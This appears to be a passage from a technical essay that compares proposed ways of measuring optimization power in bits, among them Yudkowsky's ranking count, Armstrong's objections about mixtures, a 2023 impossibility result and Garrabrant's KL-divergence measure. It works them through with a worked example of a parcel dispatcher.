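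(Entropy was a doubtful model anyway. Armstrong says that bits add up across independent tasks, so that 2 bits in one and 3 in another make 5. This is true if we count only results at least as good in both tasks. But suppose a system achieves state 6 in each of two eight-state tasks and ranks results by total utility. State 7 in one task and state 5 in the other is just as good, so 6 of the 64 combinations count, and the system gets 3.4 bits instead of 4.)

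Armstrong then tries counting mixtures as possibilities, with weight spread evenly over all mixtures of the eight states. State 7 is now a single point with no volume, and nothing else is as good, so the share of possibilities at least as good is zero and state 7 has infinitely many bits. One commenter found this unsurprising, since nobody achieves anything with complete certainty. But the infinite value makes averaging even worse. A mixture with a 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ chance of state 7, and otherwise state 0, would also average to infinitely many bits, though it is worse than almost every other mixture.

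Armstrong concluded that we have to count over whatever set of possibilities we start with, including any mixtures the system could cause. He thought this fitted badly with the Bayesian view that a mixture only represents uncertainty about which final state will occur.

### The night train

To see how much the choice of set matters, suppose the dispatcher can use a night train that is equally likely to deliver the parcel on time or a day late. Her utilities for X0, X1 and X2 are now 0, ½ and 1, so the train's expected utility is ½ · ½ + ½ · 1 = ¾.

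If we count final states, only X2 is worth at least ¾. That is one of three possibilities, which gives log₂ 3, or about 1.58, bits of optimization.

If we count all mixtures uniformly, we need the share of the triangle's area in which V is at least ¾. The train, worth ¾, is at the midpoint of the side from X1 to X2. On the side from X0 to X2, the mixture with a ¾ chance of X2 is also worth ¾. Since V is linear, the line through these two points contains every mixture worth exactly ¾, and it cuts off a small triangle at X2 that contains all the better ones. The two triangles share the angle at X2, and the small triangle's sides from X2 are ½ and ¼ as long as the large triangle's. Its area is ½ × ¼ = ⅛ of the whole, which gives log₂ 8 = 3 bits.

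If we count outputs, the dispatcher has the depot, the valley road, the express van and the train. Two of the four, the van and the train, are worth at least ¾, so the train gets log₂ 2 = 1 bit.

The other outputs work the same way:

| Output | V | Counting final states | Counting all mixtures | Counting outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depot | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Valley road | ½ | 0.58 | 1 | 0.42 |
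| Night train | ¾ | 1.58 | 3 | 1 |
| Express van | 1 | 1.58 | infinite | 2 |

Counting final states gives the train the same number of bits as the van, because no final state lies between them. Counting all mixtures gives them different numbers, but the result depends on how bad a day's delay is. If u(X1) is x, the small triangle has an area of (1 − x)/4, so the train gets 3 bits when x is ½ and 5.3 when x is 0.9. The other two counts give the train the same number of bits for any x between 0 and 1.

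If we count all mixtures, the number of bits also depends on how finely we describe the final states. With three final states, a route that delivers on time with probability 0.99 and otherwise loses the parcel gets 12.3 bits. Raising the probability to 0.999 adds 6.6 bits, because it divides both sides of the small triangle of mixtures at least as good by ten. With eight final states, that region has seven dimensions, so the same improvement would add 23 bits.

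Treating all the final states alike isn't enough to determine which weighting to use. A uniform weighting does this, but so does putting a third of the weight on each corner of the triangle, which gives the train 1.58 bits instead of 3. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) uses a symmetry condition of this kind to compare the sets of lotteries available to an agent. It counts one set as larger than another if the first has greater measure under any measure that stays the same when outcomes are swapped.

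### Counting outputs

The 2012 commenter's proposal to start with outputs instead of final states avoids both of Armstrong's difficulties with mixtures. The count includes only outputs the system can produce, so it doesn't matter which mixtures are missing. An output with an uncertain result has a rank like any other, and its bits change when its rank does. Suppose the system in Armstrong's example has nine outputs, eight that lead to the eight states for certain and one that leads to the gamble. With the original utilities, the gamble is worth 5.5 and ranks third, so it gets log₂(9/3) = 1.58 bits. If state 7 is worth ten trillion, the gamble moves up to second and gets 2.17 bits.

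The proposal also avoids a problem that Armstrong found in the words "equally likely". A final state describes the whole world, including whether the system exists. The default probabilities are for worlds without the system, but the system achieves a world that contains it. To compare the two, we have to say which world without the system is "the same" as a given world with it, even though the system may have changed a great deal and would never have allowed some of the default worlds. Armstrong thought we would need some rule for ignoring details. Counting outputs avoids this problem because it compares only things that the same system could have done.

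Yudkowsky had already suggested something similar in *Measuring Optimization Power*. If we know a plan's probable consequences and have a utility function rather than just a ranking, he writes, we may be able to say how "improbably" high the plan's expected utility is, relative to a measure over all possible plans. He derives a plan's value from u, whereas the commenter at first assigned utilities directly to outputs. Either way, the count depends only on how the plans or outputs are ranked.

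Yudkowsky's mention of a measure over plans matters because a bare count depends on how we list the outputs. Armstrong, crediting Tim Tyler, describes an agent that prints a non-negative whole number and prefers smaller ones, so it prints 0. If the printer can handle ten digits, there are 10¹⁰ possible numbers and the agent gets 33 bits. With a twenty-digit printer, it gets 66 bits for the same easy choice.

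The dispatcher's score is just as easy to change. If the depot has a hundred shelves and we count each as a separate place to leave the parcel, she has 103 outputs and the train gets 5.7 bits instead of 1. If the depot has one shelf but there are ten identical express vans, 11 of her 13 outputs are at least as good as the train, which then gets only 0.24 bits. We could count outputs that lead to the same mixture as one output. That solves the problem for the shelves and the vans, but not for the printer, where every number is a different result. And if the dispatcher can toss a coin of any bias, she can produce every mixture in the triangle, so we again have to decide how to weight infinitely many mixtures.

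A less arbitrary approach might be to weight outputs by how simple they are to describe. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) describes Vanessa Kosoy's definition of agency, which uses a policy's utility together with simplicity priors that favour policies with short descriptions. With this kind of weighting, "print 0" would have a high weight on either printer, so it would count as few bits of optimization. But how simple something is depends on the language we describe it in, and computing Kosoy's definition requires searching over all utility functions and universal Turing machines.

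Counting outputs also changes what we are measuring. If the express van breaks down, the train becomes the best of three outputs and its score rises from 1 bit to 1.58, although the parcel is no more likely to arrive on time. A king with only two possible decrees can never get more than 1 bit, while a peasant who picks the best of a thousand ways to plant a field gets about 10. This is reasonable if we want to know how well somebody chooses, but the original measure is better if we are worried about what the king might do.

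### Trying to use the utilities

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) looks for a measure that accounts for how much better one final state is than another. Achieving the second best of three outcomes should count for more if it is nearly as good as the best. But the measure shouldn't depend on the zero and unit of u, which are arbitrary.

One proposed method measures utility from the worst outcome and calculates the share of default expected utility that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. Suppose X0, X1 and X2 are equally likely by default and contribute in the ratio 0 to ½ to 1. X2 then accounts for two thirds of the total and scores −log₂(2/3) = 0.58 bits. If we add a disaster with a utility of −1,000 and no chance of happening, the three states contribute in the ratio 1,000 to 1,000.5 to 1,001. X2 now accounts for almost exactly a third of the total, and its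 score rises to 1.58 bits.

The post rejects this measure on the grounds that an invented disaster can make the score as low as we like. But by the post's own formula, the disaster only raises the score, towards Yudkowsky's original figure. The objection still works because an outcome that can't happen shouldn't affect the score.

Another attempt uses a result by John Wentworth, who converts u into a probability distribution by making each outcome's probability proportional to e to the power of its utility. The post uses 2 instead of e so that the measure stays in bits. Maximizing expected utility is then the same as minimizing cross-entropy, a standard quantity in information theory. But the difference in bits between two outputs is just their difference in expected utility, so multiplying every utility by ten increases the train's lead over the valley road from a quarter of a bit to two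 and a half bits.

### The 2023 impossibility result

A sequel in August 2023 stated formally what a good measure should do. Let P be the default mixture and Q the mixture that the system brings about. The score of Q should meet these conditions:

- It varies continuously with P, Q and u.
- Multiplying u by a positive number doesn't change it.
- Adding a constant to u doesn't change it.
- It is zero whenever V(Q) = V(P).
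- It is higher whenever V(Q) is higher.
- The score of a mixture of Q and R is the average of their scores, weighted by their proportions.

A seventh, informal condition is that the measure should be interesting and not weird. In particular, it shouldn't just repeat expected utility.

The sequel proves that any measure that meets the six formal conditions is an expected utility. The averaging condition makes the score of Q a weighted sum of the scores of its final states. Because a higher V always gives a higher score, this weighted sum ranks every mixture as u does, so the score of a final state must be c·u + d, for some positive c. The zero condition fixes d, which leaves

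score(Q) = c · (V(Q) − V(P))

The factor c can depend on P and u, provided that doubling u halves c. For example, we can divide by the difference in utility between the best and the worst final state. If X0, X1 and X2 are equally likely by default, the train then scores ¾ − ½ = ¼.

So the six formal conditions are consistent, and the impossibility comes from the demand for something more interesting. (We have to exclude systems that are indifferent between all final states. Shrinking any u towards zero leaves the score unchanged, so continuity at zero would force every u to give the same score.) The sequel treats the result as only moderately strong evidence, because a subtler choice of c might still be useful. I doubt it, because c is the same for every Q and so can't change how a system's outputs compare.

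Averaging Yudkowsky's bits meets the averaging condition but fails others. In the sequel's counterexample, three equally likely states have utilities of 0, 3 and 4. The middle state for certain has a utility of 3, and an even chance of the worst or the best has an expected utility of 2. But the middle state gets 0.58 bits and the gamble averages 0.79, so in the choice between the valley road and the mountain pass, the pass scores higher. The default mixture also scores above zero, when it should score zero. If a parcel is equally likely to be lost, late or on time when no one tries to deliver it, the average is still 0.72 bits.

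### Giving up averaging

The sequel's new proposal, from the researcher Scott Garrabrant, drops the averaging condition. It measures the smallest change that would make the default mixture as good as the mixture the system brought about. If the system makes a larger change than necessary, the excess does not add to its measured optimization.

The sequel measures change by the Kullback–Leibler divergence from P to a new mixture Q:

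sum over the final states of P's probability · log₂(P's probability / Q's probability)

Let the default again be equal chances of X0, X1 and X2. Of all the mixtures worth at least ¾, the one closest to the default gives X0, X1 and X2 probabilities of about 0.137, 0.226 and 0.637. Its divergence is 0.30 bits, so the train scores 0.30. The valley road is worth exactly as much as the default, so it scores 0. An output worse than the default scores minus the smallest change needed to turn its result into something as good as the default, so the depot scores −1.

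The express van scores infinity, because the formula divides by zero when an outcome has zero probability under Q but not under P. Armstrong got the same result by counting all mixtures. If we swap P and Q in the formula, the van scores 1.58 bits and the train 0.28. The sequel allows for other measures of change, and this example suggests the choice matters a good deal.

The sequel proves that Garrabrant's measure meets the other five formal conditions. But without averaging, we can't work out an output's score from the scores of the final states it might lead to. The train, for example, leads to X1 or X2, which score 0 and infinity, but the train scores 0.30. This is a serious loss for anyone who wanted optimization to resemble information, where the entropy of a source is the average information in its messages. It matters less to a dispatcher comparing routes, since the scores still rank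 every output by its expected utility.

### Rankings, predictions and a free parameter

The researcher Alex Altair thinks the search for a utility-based measure starts from a mistaken premise. In the discussion below *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, he argues that optimization only means moving up a ranking, and that agents need utilities because a ranking alone often doesn't determine which of two uncertain results to prefer.

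Bagiński (2024), in *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame*, argues that the same problem arises when comparing optimizers. Suppose one agent achieves the best state or the third best, with equal probability, and another achieves the second best or the fourth best. He says we can't tell from a ranking alone which agent optimizes more. That is true only if the second agent has a better than even chance of achieving the second-best state. Otherwise the first agent's mixture stochastically dominates the second's, and the ranking is enough to compare them.

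Bagiński considers assigning each state a value in bits, calculated from a reference distribution. We can then add up each agent's expected bits over time, but this makes the best optimizer the one that collects the most reward, and he doubts that the purely ordinal idea still contributes much. Armstrong's objection also applies here, because a gamble's expected bits may not match its value to the agent whose performance we want to measure.

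*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) uses bits for a different purpose: to measure how much better we can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it pursues a known utility function than by assuming that it acts at random. The predictions come from policies that are as random as possible for a given level of expected utility. For a single choice, such a policy picks each output with a probability proportional to e^(b·V), where V is the output's expected utility and b can be any number, positive or negative.

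Suppose the dispatcher always takes the train. The best prediction of this kind uses a b of about 1.67 and gives the train a 29% chance, compared with 25% for a random choice among her four outputs. That is an improvement of only 0.2 bits, because somebody who wanted the parcel to arrive on time would be more likely to take the van. If she always takes the van, a large positive b predicts it almost perfectly and she scores 2 bits. She also scores 2 bits if she always leaves the parcel in the depot, because a large negative b predicts that just as well. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* acknowledges that one might prefer to score such a policy negatively.

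*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) treats optimization power as a non-negative parameter, k, instead of calculating it from results. With k = 0, the agent leaves the initial probabilities of the states unchanged. As k increases, the expected value of the agent's target never falls, and it approaches the highest value in any state as k goes to infinity. These conditions would still hold if we replaced k with k², so they don't determine whether one agent has twice the optimization power of another.
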